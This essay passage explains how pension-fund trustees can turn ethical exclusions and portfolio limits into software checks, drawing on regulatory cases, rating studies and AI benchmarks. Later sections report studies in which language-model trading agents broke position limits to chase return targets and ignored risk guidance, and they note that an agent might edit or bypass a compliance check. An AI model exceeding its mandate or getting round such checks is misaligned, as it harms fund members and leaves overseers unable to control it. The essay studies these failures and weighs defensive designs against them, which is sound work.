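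Exclusion may affect a company more through publicity than through its share price. When a big fund excludes a company, it can embarrass the company, worry its customers and prompt other funds to look again. But a fund that sells its shares loses most of its power to vote, propose resolutions and talk to the board. Under a rule meant to influence companies, the fund would therefore keep its shares in the clothing company, tell it exactly what must change and by when, and exclude it only if it refused. The fund would also promise to buy back in after reform, because a company that expects permanent exclusion has no reason to reform. The same rule would do little about tobacco, since pressure will not persuade a cigarette maker to stop making cigarettes. American plans have less room for this approach, because both the *Spence* injunction and the 2026 proposal cover votes and engagement as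 well as purchases.

Others may want the fund to condemn forced labour publicly. The Law Commission refers to this aim when it gives "showing disapproval of certain industries" as an example of a non-financial factor. A quiet sale doesn't achieve it, so the fund has to name the company and explain the decision. It may be sensible to pick a few flagrant cases rather than publish a long list that few people would read. The fund could also exclude a company it has never invested in.

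Public condemnation needs more agreement among members than the other two aims, because the fund speaks in their name. A member who is indifferent to forced labour loses very little when Millbrook sells £3 million of shares. But if she disagrees with the fund's public statement about a war or a foreign government, the fund has attributed to her an opinion she rejects, and she can't leave. Millbrook's board would be wise to condemn only acts that almost everyone condemns, such as making cluster bombs, and to justify selling tobacco shares as a way to avoid complicity.

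These aims conflict in practice. If the clothing company promises reform within two years, a fund worried about complicity would sell today, and one that wants influence would stay and vote. One that wants to condemn the company might sell and publicly announce why, then find it awkward to reinvest. A human or automated manager given only the instruction "no companies that use forced labour" cannot tell which aim the members have, so the trustees have to give the reason along with the ban.

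## Turning a moral commitment into a rule software can check

Once Millbrook's trustees have given their reason for avoiding tobacco, somebody has to write the ban as a test that a computer can run on each of the fund's two thousand companies. "No tobacco companies" is too vague, because people who agree about smoking can still disagree about whether a supermarket, a maker of cigarette filters or a bank that lends to cigarette firms is a tobacco company.

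### The tobacco ban, decision by decision

Suppose the reason is complicity and the fund owns shares in Harlow, an invented food group with revenue of £10 billion. It makes £400 million worth of cigarettes a year and distributes another £300 million worth of other firms' brands.

One data vendor counts only manufacturing and puts Harlow's tobacco revenue at 4%, while another also counts distribution and puts it at 7%. The mandate's threshold is 5%, so Harlow passes with the first vendor's data and fails with the second's, although neither vendor has made a mistake. The mandate refers to revenue from "making" tobacco products, so the 4% is the relevant figure and the manager may keep the shares. But the members' reason for the ban also applies to distribution, since a distributor profits from cigarettes too. The manager shouldn't resolve this by switching vendors. That would change what the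 ban covers, which only the trustees may do, and a manager who could choose between vendors could always pick the one whose data allowed a favourite share.

The trustees therefore have to settle what counts as tobacco business, along with six other matters that the original three words leave open.

| Decision | A rule the trustees might adopt |
|---|---|
| Activity | Making or distributing tobacco products; shops have a separate limit of 20% of revenue |
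| Threshold | 5% or more of revenue |
| Subsidiaries | Add a share of each part-owned company's revenue; every issuer in a group gets the parent's result |
| Funds within funds | Count the tobacco holdings inside them, up to a limit of 0.05% of Millbrook's assets |
| Data source | The company's audited accounts, or failing that one named vendor's figure |
| Date | The last full financial year, checked monthly; sell within 90 days of a failure |
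| Missing data | Mark the company "unknown", buy no more, and have an analyst decide within 30 days |

With this rule Harlow fails, at 7%.

A percentage threshold is lenient towards large companies. Harlow sells £400 million of cigarettes, four times as much as a specialist with £100 million in sales, but the rule bans only the specialist. Members worried about complicity can accept that, because only a small part of each pound they invest in Harlow goes into tobacco. Members who want to reduce smoking, or to condemn the people responsible for most of it, have more reason to care about the £400 million. Norway's 30% revenue threshold for coal also allowed investment in large mining groups, so in 2019 Norway added absolute limits, including one of 20 million tonnes of coal a year.

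Part-owned companies can hide almost any amount of tobacco. A parent that controls a cigarette maker normally includes all of that company's sales in its own accounts, but a parent with a 30% stake usually includes none of them. Suppose a holding company has £2 billion of other revenue and owns 30% of a cigarette maker with sales of £4 billion. Its reported tobacco revenue is zero. The rule in the table gives a different figure:

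tobacco share = (own tobacco revenue + stake × tobacco revenue of the part-owned company) / (own revenue + stake × total revenue of the part-owned company)

That comes to £1.2 billion out of £3.2 billion, or 37.5%. Bonds create the reverse problem, because large groups often borrow through a subsidiary that sells nothing and only passes the money on. Harlow Finance has no tobacco revenue in its own accounts, so the check has to give every issuer its parent's result.

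Millbrook may also own tobacco shares through a fund run by someone else. If it has £200 million in an index fund that is 0.8% tobacco, it owns £1.6 million of tobacco shares and can't tell the index fund to sell them. The trustees can leave that fund or accept a small tolerance. The limit in the table is £5 million, which is 0.05% of £10 billion. Members should know about this tolerance, because allowing any tobacco shares breaks a promise of "no tobacco".

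Annual figures go out of date. If Harlow publishes its 2025 accounts in March 2026, they remain the latest until March 2027, fifteen months after the end of the year they describe. A company could buy a cigarette maker in the meantime, so the trustees might also require a new check after any large acquisition. A company that moves between 4.9% and 5.1% would make the fund sell its shares one year and buy them back the next, unless the rule readmits companies only after, say, two years below 4%.

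Missing data does the most damage when nobody plans for it, because programs often turn a blank field into a zero, which passes the check. If the vendor has no tobacco figure for 120 of Millbrook's companies, such a program will report that all 120 comply. An analyst can clear most of them in minutes because they are in industries, such as software, that rarely involve tobacco. The rest are likely to be the companies that disclose least.

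### Islamic finance screens

Islamic law forbids interest as well as profits from businesses such as alcohol and gambling. Nearly every listed company pays interest on debt or earns it on cash, so a strict rule would leave Muslim investors with very few shares to choose from. Scholars responded by setting tolerances that a computer can check. The best-known set is Standard 21 of the Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), a standard-setter in Bahrain. AAOIFI's *Financial Paper (Shares and Bonds)* (2021) contains the English text.

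A company's main business has to be lawful. Beyond that, the standard is usually quoted with three limits:

- interest-bearing debt of no more than 30% of the company's market value;
- interest-earning deposits of no more than 30% of its market value;
- income from prohibited sources of no more than 5% of total income.

*Computational Implementation of AAOIFI Standard 21 for US Public Equities* (2026) describes software that applies the standard to about 12,500 American shares. The software uses the same 5% limit for income but sets the debt limit at 33%, as several commercial Islamic indexes do. Two programs described as applying Standard 21 can therefore give opposite answers about a company with debt at 31%. The difference in limits is small, but investors have no reason to suspect it unless somebody publishes the limit used.

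The choice of denominator matters more than the three points. Suppose a company worth £2 billion has £560 million of debt, or 28%. If its share price falls by a fifth, the company is worth £1.6 billion, its debt ratio rises to 35%, and it fails the screen without borrowing more. A fund that follows the screen then has to sell after the fall. To avoid this, some index providers average the market value over two or three years, and others divide by the company's total assets. Each method is defensible, but in a crash each produces a different list of permitted shares.

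Even when a company passes the screen, investors must give away their share of its prohibited income, a step Islamic finance calls purification or cleansing. *ISRA-Bloomberg Sharīʿah stock screening and income cleansing methodologies* sets out both a screen and a cleansing method. Under the usual reading of Standard 21, the investor divides the company's prohibited income by its number of shares and multiplies the result by the number held. If a company has £500 million of income, £15 million of it from interest, and 100 million shares, the prohibited part is 15p a share. A fund with two million shares gives £300,000 to charity. Another common method applies only to dividends. Because 3% of this company's income is prohibited, a dividend of £1 a share would require the same fund to give away 3p a share, or £60,000.

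Islamic screens separate two questions that Millbrook's tobacco rule combines, whether a fund may own a company and whether it may keep all the profit. This would suit members who object to profiting from cigarettes. If Millbrook earned £150,000 a year from shares in a company with 4% of its business in tobacco, it could give away £6,000 a year instead of selling the shares. The trustees would still need legal authority to give away even a small amount of pension money. Purification would not help members who want to change what the company does, because it would have no noticeable effect on the company.

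### Why ethical ratings disagree

Harlow's two tobacco figures differ because the vendors count different activities, and anyone can reconcile them by reading their definitions. Trustees may want to avoid writing definitions by buying a rating, a single score for how ethically a company behaves, and excluding companies that score below a certain grade.

*Aggregate Confusion*, a 2022 paper by the economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared such scores for the same companies from six major agencies. The correlation between two agencies' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings, which assess whether a company will repay its debts, agree far more closely.

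To see what 0.54 means for an exclusion list, suppose that scores are normally distributed and that two agencies each list the worst fifth of companies. Only about 46% of the companies on one list would also be on the other, so a fund that changed agencies would replace more than half of its exclusions even if no one's moral views had changed.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into a common set of categories, which let them divide the disagreement into three sources. Differences in scope, such as whether a rating covers lobbying, accounted for 38% of it. Differences in weight, meaning how much each category counts towards the total, accounted for 6%. The remaining 56% came from measurement, where agencies assess the same thing with different indicators. For example, one agency might judge how a company treats its workers by how many leave each year, and another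 by how many sue it. The researchers also found a rater effect, in which an agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in the others.

Differences in weights explain only a small share of the disagreement between the agencies, which mostly disagree about the facts or how to measure them. Software that applied Millbrook members' own weights to the category scores would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place. Averaging the six ratings would cancel some random error, but it would also blend different ideas of good conduct into a score that matches none of them. A rule based on one stated fact, such as tobacco revenue, covers fewer issues, but a member can find out what it means.

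This evidence covers overall ratings and their categories, and agencies probably agree more about which companies make cigarettes. The evidence counts most against a mandate that requires "companies with a good ethical rating" and lets the manager choose the agency.

### Three funds that did not apply their own rules

Regulators have punished funds for moral promises that their screening could not keep. Three cases went wrong at different points in the table.

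Wahed Invest, a robo-adviser in New York, advertised portfolios that complied with Islamic law and stressed on its website how important purification was. The SEC (2022) found that it had no written procedures for ensuring that the portfolios continued to comply. Such procedures matter because a company that passes the screen in January may borrow too heavily to pass in June. Wahed paid $300,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The payment also settled findings that the firm had advertised funds of its own that did not exist, failed to carry out the rebalancing it had promised, and used clients' money to start its own exchange-traded fund without first disclosing the conflict of interest.

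According to IFN Fintech, Wahed replied that the SEC had criticised its written policies, not its compliance with Islamic law, which the SEC does not judge. That is a fair description of the finding, as the SEC did not identify any forbidden shares. But a client who paid for continuing compliance could not know whether Wahed had checked it, and without written procedures Wahed would have struggled to prove that it had.

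WisdomTree, an American fund manager, broke its commitment because it relied on incomplete data. From March 2020 to November 2022, it told investors in three funds that it would exclude companies involved in fossil fuels or tobacco "regardless of revenue measures", which is a threshold of zero in the table's terms. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Charges Adviser for Failing to Adhere to Its Own Investment Criteria* (2025) explains that its vendors' data identified only some of the companies involved. The funds therefore invested in companies that mined and transported coal, distributed natural gas and sold tobacco in shops. WisdomTree knew about the gaps but neither bought more data nor investigated further. It paid $4 million, again without admitting or denying the findings.

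The case shows the risk of promising a strict rule without the data to apply it. A 5% threshold needs reasonable data on large tobacco businesses, but a threshold of zero needs a complete record, which would be very hard to compile, of every company's minor activities, down to each petrol station that sells cigarettes. WisdomTree could have bought better data or promised less. In November 2022 it rewrote the prospectuses to describe the data its model actually used, and in February 2024 it closed the funds.

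Vanguard's Australian arm ran an "ethically conscious" bond fund whose screening failed mainly at checking subsidiaries. The fund tracked an index that Bloomberg had designed at Vanguard's request. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd* (2024) describes three gaps in the screening. Researchers generally examined only companies listed on a stock exchange. Where several companies in a group shared a stock exchange code, researchers examined the one with the most debt and applied its result to the others. The third gap concerned business activities rather than subsidiaries, because from July 2020 the fossil fuel screen did not exclude companies for earning money from transporting thermal coal or exploring for it.

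The shared code is the least obvious of these gaps. Suppose a group's car-loan company has £6 billion of bonds and its brewery has £1 billion, all under one code. Researchers check the car-loan company and find no alcohol, so the brewery's bonds pass too. The rule in my table would at least catch the brewery if alcohol made up enough of the whole group's revenue.

The Vanguard fund held at least 23 securities from 12 issuers that broke its criteria, and the index held at least 144 from 39. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)*, the judge, O'Bryan (2024), also recorded that about 74% of the fund by value had not gone through any ethical screening in February 2021. But governments and pools of loans had issued many of the fund's bonds, and among ordinary corporate bonds, 6.4% by value were unscreened. Vanguard had promised on its website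 and in its disclosure documents to screen only companies, so the 6.4% is the better measure of how misleading those statements were. The 74% is relevant to its press release and a video interview, where it had promised to screen everything.

Vanguard argued that the screening could not have mattered much to investors, because they did not rush to leave once it disclosed the gaps. O'Bryan rejected this, because tax and past performance affect a decision to sell but not the original decision to buy. Vanguard paid a penalty of A$12.9 million for breaking its promise, although Bloomberg had designed the index. ASIC (2024), the Australian regulator, called the penalty its highest yet for exaggerated ethical claims. It was nearly four times the A$3.35 million in revenue that Vanguard earned from the fund between 2018 and 2022.

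### Conduct, which no ratio captures

A tobacco rule can rest on a number because company accounts show cigarette sales, but they don't show forced labour. The standard definition of forced labour, from a 1930 treaty, is work that a person is made to do under threat of a penalty and has not offered to do voluntarily. A program can search for signs of it, such as employers who keep workers' passports or recruiters who charge workers for their jobs. But somebody has to decide whether a factory that says it holds passports for safekeeping is threatening its workers, how responsible a clothing brand is for its suppliers' suppliers, and whether a promise to reform is sincere.

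Norway's handling of the French group Bolloré and its parent company took judgement that nobody could have written as a threshold. The Council on Ethics recommended excluding both in 2024, over concerns that included sexual violence and abuses of workers' rights. The central bank's board chose to talk to the companies first, for up to two years. It excluded them in 2025, after attempts at dialogue.

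Language models can help search for evidence. In 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management began using them to screen every company on the first day it enters the fund's share portfolio. The models scan public information, search more deeply where they find signs of trouble, and summarise the results. Within 24 hours of a purchase, staff receive flags about possible links to forced labour, corruption or fraud, and they always review the information before making a decision. The managers find the tools most useful for small companies in emerging markets, where the only report of an abuse may be in a local newspaper that no data vendor reads.

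The managers report selling several holdings before other investors reacted to the risks. They chose which successes to describe, so these cases do not show how often the models miss an abuse or raise a false alarm. The screening is also designed to manage financial risk, not to apply the suspended ethical exclusions, so reviewers applying a moral rule to the same flags would need a different test.

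Human review is essential because serious wrongdoing is rare. Norway's wealth fund invests in about 7,200 companies, according to Reuters' *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks*. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of them use forced labour, and that a screen catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 65 | 356 | 421 |
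| Not flagged | 7 | 6,772 | 6,779 |
| Total | 72 | 7,128 | 7,200 |

A screen that sounds 90% or 95% accurate would therefore be wrong about more than five out of six of the companies it flagged. If software automatically sold the fund's holdings in all 421, the fund would drop 356 innocent companies, and publishing the exclusion list would defame them. If a person spends two days on each flag, reviewing them all takes 842 working days, or almost a year's work for four analysts.

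A second screen can reduce that work. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, 76 companies would fail both screens and 58 of them would be guilty, but the number of guilty companies missed would double from 7 to 14. Two language models that read the same false newspaper story will make the same mistake, so the second screen should use different evidence, such as customs records or interviews with workers.

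The fund's own figures for 2025 suggest that most concerns end without a sale, though they are not a test of the language models. Daily news monitoring led staff to analyse 200 companies and to sell or avoid 18. The quarterly review of existing holdings led to 695 analyses and one sale. The other companies were not necessarily innocent, since the managers also opened or continued talks with 73 companies after their checks.

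Missing data is a worse problem here, because a model may find no reports of abuse either when a company treats its workers well or when it operates in a country where journalists are imprisoned. If the software records both cases as "no concerns", the fund will gradually favour companies in places where nobody can report on them. A conduct screen should therefore record how much information was available, and classify a lack of reports from a high-risk region as "unknown".

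### From plain language to typed limits

Trustees write mandates in sentences, and language models can now translate those sentences into settings for a program. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that each manage an imaginary $1 million in large American shares. The mandate is translated once, before trading starts. It can be a single word, and a given word always produces the same limits. "Conservative" means at most 5% in one company, at most 30 companies, and 10% in cash. "Balanced" means at most 10% in one company and at most 20 companies, and "aggressive" means at most 25% in one company and at most 10 companies.

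For anything longer, such as "a cautious retiree", a language model fills in the same fixed set of fields and attaches a confidence level. Each of these typed limits accepts only a certain kind of value, so the model cannot enter "fairly low" where the program needs a percentage. If confidence is low or the mandate contradicts itself, the system flags the mandate and uses the balanced limits.

The flag is a good idea, but the default is questionable. The balanced default would let an agent put twice as much of a cautious retiree's money into one company as the conservative limits allow, and it would drop the cash reserve. A safer system would use the strictest limits that any reasonable reading supports, or wait for an answer. The procedure also relies on the model's own estimate of its confidence, so it offers no protection against a confident misreading.

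Moral commitments pose a more basic difficulty because the limits that Cai and colleagues list cover the size and number of holdings and the amount of cash, but not what a company makes. If the retiree adds "and nothing from tobacco", the model may interpret the phrase correctly but have no field in which to record it. Designers can add a field for exclusions, but members will always have objections that nobody foresaw. The translator should therefore list every phrase it could not convert, so that the trustees know from the first day which parts of their mandate the software will not enforce.

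Five language models proposed 90 portfolios under the balanced mandate, and none exceeded the simple caps on size or number. The models had no direct access to a separate limit on hard-to-sell shares, and 37 of the 90 portfolios needed cuts to meet it. Cai and colleagues still use ordinary code to enforce every limit, and do not assume that compliance would be the same with other models or tighter mandates.

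A model told to apply a well-known policy, such as Norway's exclusion criteria, may get steps wrong if nobody has translated the policy into explicit rules. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tested how well models know the decision procedures of famous investors and funds. The best models scored about 0.9 out of 1 on an overall measure. When each step was checked separately, however, the leading models reproduced about 77% of steps correctly, and 57% to 62% when applying a procedure to a new case. These results are preliminary and come from four models that newer ones have since overtaken. The gap between the two measures still matters, because a fluent answer can omit the one step that should have ended the analysis. The benchmark itself describes Norway's policy as immediate divestment from any company on the Council on Ethics' list, which is not what happened with Bolloré.

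Trustees can test whether a rule matches their commitment without reading any code. They can list twenty companies, write down the answer they expect for each, and compare those answers with the software's. The list should include awkward cases such as Harlow, its finance subsidiary, a chain of corner shops and a company with no data. The exercise will often reveal disagreements among the trustees, which are better discovered before the software starts selling shares.

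### Rules against open standards

The tobacco test is a rule, which means somebody works out most of the answer in advance. "Avoid companies that do serious harm" is a standard, which leaves the answer to whoever applies it. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are worth the effort when the same question comes up often. Checking two thousand companies for tobacco every month means 24,000 checks a year, and no committee could deliberate over each one. Cases like Bolloré are rare and differ from one another, so a detailed rule would take a great deal of work to write and might never fit.

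Rules also make promises enforceable. The SEC could show that WisdomTree had broken its promise because "regardless of revenue measures" had a definite meaning. If the firm had promised only to "consider ethical factors", it could have held the same shares with little risk of a penalty. Trustees therefore have a reason to refuse vague language, even though managers have a reason to prefer it.

Critics usually object that rules exclude the wrong companies and miss some that they should exclude. If the limit is 5% of revenue, a group with 5.2% of its revenue in tobacco can sell a small brand and pass at 4.9%, with its business almost unchanged. New products can also fall outside a rule's wording. Some nicotine pouches contain no tobacco leaf, so a ban on "tobacco products" may not cover them, though a nurse who objects to companies that profit from addiction would see little difference.

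Language models weaken Kaplow's case for rules because they make standards easy to apply. A manager could use one to assess overnight whether each of the two thousand companies does serious harm. But the judgements may still be inconsistent. If a model excludes Harlow in six runs out of ten, the fund's policy depends on which run the manager used, and a new version of the model could change the policy without any decision by the trustees. A company would also find a model's general impression harder to dispute than a failed revenue test, where it can point to an error in the figures.

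For product bans, a rule should decide the clear cases and refer a narrow range of doubtful ones to a person, along with the trustees' written reason for the ban. Millbrook might exclude companies at 5% or more, pass those below 2%, and refer the rest and any new nicotine product. For conduct, the trustees must rely mainly on a standard, with software gathering evidence and people judging it. In both cases, reviewers should record the reasons for their decisions. If ten referrals about nicotine pouches all come out the same way, the trustees can add pouches to the rule so that later cases don't need review.

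## Making an automated manager obey the rules

Once Millbrook's trustees have turned their limits and bans into tests a computer can run, they still need a way to make the manager pass them. If the fund has promised to stay out of tobacco and buys cigarette shares on Monday, it has broken that promise even if someone discovers the purchase on Friday.

The aim is to keep the fund inside its feasible set, the set of portfolios that satisfy every rule in force. Suppose a fund can hold only three assets, whose weights must add up to 100%. Without further rules, the possible portfolios form a triangle, with one corner for each asset held alone. Capping each asset at 40% leaves a smaller triangle in the middle, with corners at (40, 40, 20), (40, 20, 40) and (20, 40, 40). If the trustees then ban the first asset, no portfolio satisfies every rule, because the other two can add up to at most 80%.

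Trustees can accidentally set rules that no portfolio can satisfy. In *FinSkillBench*, a benchmark of investment tasks, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) prepared 144 portfolio problems using 30 American shares and three levels of strictness. All 48 problems at the strictest level turned out to have no solution. A manager given such rules has to break at least one of them, so trustees should check that a solution exists before they adopt a new limit. They should also say whether the fund may hold cash when the rules allow nothing else.

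The feasible set can restrict only what the fund holds, not how those holdings later perform. A program can block an order that would take shares above 70% of the fund, but it can't stop falling prices from breaching a limit on drawdown, the largest fall from a peak. *PortBench* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) gave ten language models investor profiles that included such a limit. Every model stayed within its limits in the rising market of 2024, but in replays of three past market crises, every model failed at least one under the cautious profile.

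### Instructing the model

The easiest way to keep a language model within the rules is to write them into its instructions. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 simulated decisions in jobs such as managing a portfolio, approving credit and setting wages. Some of the portfolio cases had a position limit, which caps how much of one asset the agent may hold. No model exceeded the limit when the user asked it to. But when the agents had a return target and nobody asked them to exceed the limit, two models did so in 92% and 94% of their trades, and two others in more than 30%.

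Developers train models to refuse misconduct, so a model may refuse a direct request to break a rule but still break it to meet a return target, which looks like ordinary work. Trustees who test a system by asking it to buy more of an asset than the rules allow may therefore learn very little about what it will do when it is behind on its target.

The results from Cai and colleagues look much better, since none of the 90 portfolios in their test exceeded the simple caps. In 24 of them, the largest holding was exactly at the 10% cap, so the models evidently read the limit and used all of it. But they built each portfolio in a single step, without a rising performance target. In a separate test, Ling and colleagues ran agents for 30 periods with memory of earlier periods, and compared a rising target with a fixed one. Some agents that complied at first began to break the rules as the target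 rose.

Trials with real money have given less clear evidence. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade contracts on future events for 57 days, and all six lost between 16% and 31%. The platform's code stopped any model from putting more than 15% of its account into one market, while the prompt offered general guidance on managing risk. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coded limits held and that the models frequently ignored the guidance. The losses alone would not prove that the models ignored it, because the prompt encouraged them to trade only when they expected to profit, and a model that followed this advice but forecast badly would also have lost money.

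Newer models will probably follow instructions better. GPT-5.4, one of the models Ling and colleagues tested, already broke explicit numerical rules in only 3.5% of its actions across all the jobs. But a manager places so many orders that even a much lower rate would matter. If a system places 20,000 orders a year and breaks a rule in one out of a thousand, the fund will have 20 breaches a year to explain.

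### Why a penalty sets a price

A trained allocator learns from a score, so engineers often deduct a penalty from the score when it breaks a rule. Let x be the weight the fund holds in a banned asset, a the extra return that asset offers over the alternatives, and p the penalty for each unit of weight. Buying the asset changes the score by

(a − p) × x

If tobacco shares are expected to earn 2% more than the rest and the penalty is 3% per unit, each unit of tobacco lowers the score by 1%, and the system buys none. If tobacco shares then become cheap and their expected advantage rises to 5%, each unit raises the score by 2%. The system will then buy as much tobacco as the other limits allow, even though the trustees' view of smoking has not changed.

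Some engineers make the penalty grow with the square of the breach, so small breaches are penalized very little. The change in score becomes ax − kx², where k sets the strength of the penalty, and is highest at x = a/(2k). With k at 0.2, the system puts 5% of the fund into tobacco if the advantage is 2%, and 12.5% if it is 5%. However large k is, a small enough breach still raises the score.

Raising the penalty p (in the first version) works if p exceeds any advantage the system will ever forecast from breaking a rule, but nobody knows that figure in advance. A very large penalty can also keep the system from learning the rest of its task. A related method limits the average severity of breaches instead of penalizing each one, but the system can still break a rule badly on a few days if it complies on the others.

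An automated manager can reasonably be allowed to break some rules when the expected return is high enough. If the trustees cap each company at 3% only to reduce risk, a holding of 3.1% with an excellent expected return does no harm. But members who refuse to profit from cigarettes have not agreed to accept those profits if the return is higher.

### Training the rules into the policy

In *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) tested whether a learner could absorb a mandate so well that it needed no supervision. Their system divided a portfolio each day among ten exchange-traded funds: five in shares, three in bonds, and two in gold and silver. It could not borrow, hold cash or bet on prices falling. A separate statistical model sorted each day into one of three market states, and six rules changed with the state.

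| Limit | Bull market | Bear market | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares (a floor and a cap) | 40–80% | 15–50% | 0–30% |
| Bonds (a floor and a cap) | 10–40% | 25–60% | 30–100% |
| Gold and silver, at least | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Concentration score, at most | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The concentration score is the sum of the squared weights, the same measure that Ross and Lo applied to clients' details. No fixed portfolio can meet the mandate all the time, because the mandate requires at least 40% in shares in a bull market and allows at most 30% in a crisis.

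The new method adds a safety term to what the system tries to minimise in training. For each rule r, it first measures the slack, which is how far the portfolio is inside the limit. With 40% in shares during a crisis, the slack on the 30% cap is −0.10. Any slack above 0.02 counts as 0.02, so the system gains nothing by staying far from a limit. The method then turns the slack into a score between 0 and 1:

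Pᵣ = σ(50 × slackᵣ) / σ(50 × 0.02), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The score is 1 for a portfolio with two points to spare, 0.68 for one exactly at the limit, 0.37 for one that is two points over and 0.009 for one that is ten points over. Multiplying the six scores gives P, a smooth stand-in for a yes-or-no answer on whether the portfolio obeys the mandate. The system varies its choices at random while it learns, so the method draws eight portfolios it might choose that day and averages their scores to get P̂. Training then minimises

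L = L(return) + λ × (−log P̂)

where L(return) is the usual measure of how poorly the system earns returns and λ is the weight given to the rules, set at 0.15. If all eight portfolios obey comfortably, the second term is zero. If all eight exceed one cap by ten points, −log P̂ is 4.7.

The researchers trained each version five times on data from 2005 to 2020, then tested it on data from January 2021 to May 2026 with nothing correcting its choices. They compared it with systems trained on return alone, a system with an ordinary penalty in its score, and a simple allocator that starts from equal weights and moves to a nearby permitted portfolio whenever the rules require it. The last column shows the Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by volatility.

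| Method | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return alone | 96.2% | 100% | 116% | 0.76 |
| Return alone, with the market state as an input | 97.9% | 98.1% | 92% | 0.69 |
| Ordinary penalty | 33.4% | 56.5% | 59% | 0.74 |
| New safety term | 4.8% | 25.2% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Equal weights with projection | 0% | 0% | 58% | 0.80 |

When the system was given data on the market state but no penalty, it raised its allocation to shares from 55% in bull markets to 68% in crises, the opposite of what the mandate required.

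The new safety term did far better than the ordinary penalty, but the main comparison uses only one penalty weight, and a heavier one might have narrowed the gap. The formula adds the safety term to return, with λ setting the rate of exchange between them, so Yıldız and colleagues overstate the case when they say that the term promotes compliance directly instead of trading it against return. Well beyond a limit, each extra point of portfolio weight adds about 0.5 to −log P̂, much as an ordinary penalty would. The more important difference is probably in how the system learns. The safety term indicates which weights to move, and in which direction, for each rule and each day, whereas the signal from an ordinary penalty is mixed with that day's market noise.

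Increasing λ did not eliminate the breaches. As λ rose from 0.01 to 0.15, the breach rate fell from 22.9% to about 7% and then levelled off near 5%, or about twelve trading days a year. The system was slow to sell shares when a crisis began and slow to buy them back afterwards. Late detection of the new market state explained about a third of the crisis breaches. The 25.2% figure is rough because the test included only 97 crisis days, but trustees write such rules for those days.

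The simple allocator never broke the mandate because its design prevents it from doing so. Its better Sharpe ratio is weaker evidence in its favor, because a ratio measured over five years has a standard error of about 0.4 and the study ignored trading costs. Still, trustees would need a good reason to prefer a system that earned less, broke the mandate every month and was much harder to explain.

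Yıldız and colleagues accept that a working fund needs a check on every order, but argue that a system trained on the rules will need less correction. When their system broke a limit on shares, bonds or metals, it typically went over by 4.6 points, compared with about 20 for systems trained on return alone. Training is therefore a useful addition to a check on orders, but cannot replace it.

### Correcting or blocking the order

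Projection replaces a portfolio that breaks a rule with the nearest one that does not. If w₀ is the manager's draft, the program finds the permitted portfolio w that minimises the sum of the squared differences between their weights:

(w₁ − w₀₁)² + (w₂ − w₀₂)² + … + (wₙ − w₀ₙ)²

If the draft portfolio is (60, 30, 10) and each asset is capped at 40%, the first asset has to lose 20 points and the other two have to gain 20 between them. Splitting the gain evenly adds 10² + 10² = 200 to the sum of squared changes, while giving it all to one asset would add 20² = 400. The nearest permitted portfolio is therefore (40, 40, 20).

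The third asset's weight doubled from 10% to 20% because an engineer chose to measure distance with squares. The manager wanted only 10%, and the trustees' rule said only that no asset may exceed 40%. Projection can also make the fund buy an asset the manager rejected. If there is a fourth asset with a proposed weight of zero, projection turns (60, 30, 10, 0) into roughly (40, 36.7, 16.7, 6.7). If that fourth asset is a fund run by the manager's sister company, the correction also creates a conflict of interest.

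Trustees can avoid this by deciding where the money goes. They might put it in cash, or divide it among the manager's existing choices in proportion to their size until each reaches the cap. The second rule would turn the four-asset draft into (40, 40, 20, 0).

*BiasMix-Finance* (Kukreja, Kukreja et al., 2026) tested projection on portfolios drafted by language models. Three models divided money among 16 exchange-traded funds for cautious, moderate and aggressive investors. Each investor had caps on volatility, fees, concentration and the share held in any single fund or sector. The prompts also contained a temptation, such as a strong preference for technology or excitement about small companies. In the final test, each model answered 21 scenarios in three ways: directly, after criticising its own draft, and by producing five candidates from which the program picked the least bad.

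Of the 189 first drafts, 127 (67.2%) broke at least one cap. After projection, none did. The result after projection is easy to trust despite the small test, because a working projection always returns a permitted portfolio if one exists. The first-draft failure rate is a much weaker guide to ordinary use, because the prompts pushed the models towards bad portfolios, the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers deliberately left the cautious investor a tiny range of permitted portfolios. Every draft for that investor failed, compared with about 51% of the other drafts.

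The median correction was 0.066, about the same as moving 4.7% of the portfolio from one fund to another, but that includes the third of drafts that needed no correction. For cautious investors, the average correction was large enough that the program was choosing much of the portfolio itself. It ranged from 0.22 to 0.46 depending on the model and method, and the first example above, which moved a fifth of the portfolio, has a size of 0.245.

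A program can also block a bad order and leave the manager to propose another. Wang and colleagues' trading agent checks every order against limits on trade size, total exposure and exposure to any one event. It stops opening positions after a large loss, refuses contracts not on an approved list, and records the reason for each refusal. The language model cannot override these checks because they run outside its prompt. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes the engineering problem as building overrides that an agent can't bypass and that don't slow trading too much.

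A program that refuses every order that would leave the fund in breach can keep it over its limit. If a rally takes Millbrook's shares to 71% of the fund, the program would refuse a sale that brings them down to 70.5%, because that is still over the limit. The check should therefore allow trades that reduce a breach without causing another.

Who controls the program also matters. An agent with a programming environment and a brokerage account may be able to edit a check that runs on the manager's computers, or send orders that bypass it. Millbrook's trustees could ask the bank that holds the fund's assets to run the check and refuse any order that has not passed.

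### From allocation limits to moral exclusions

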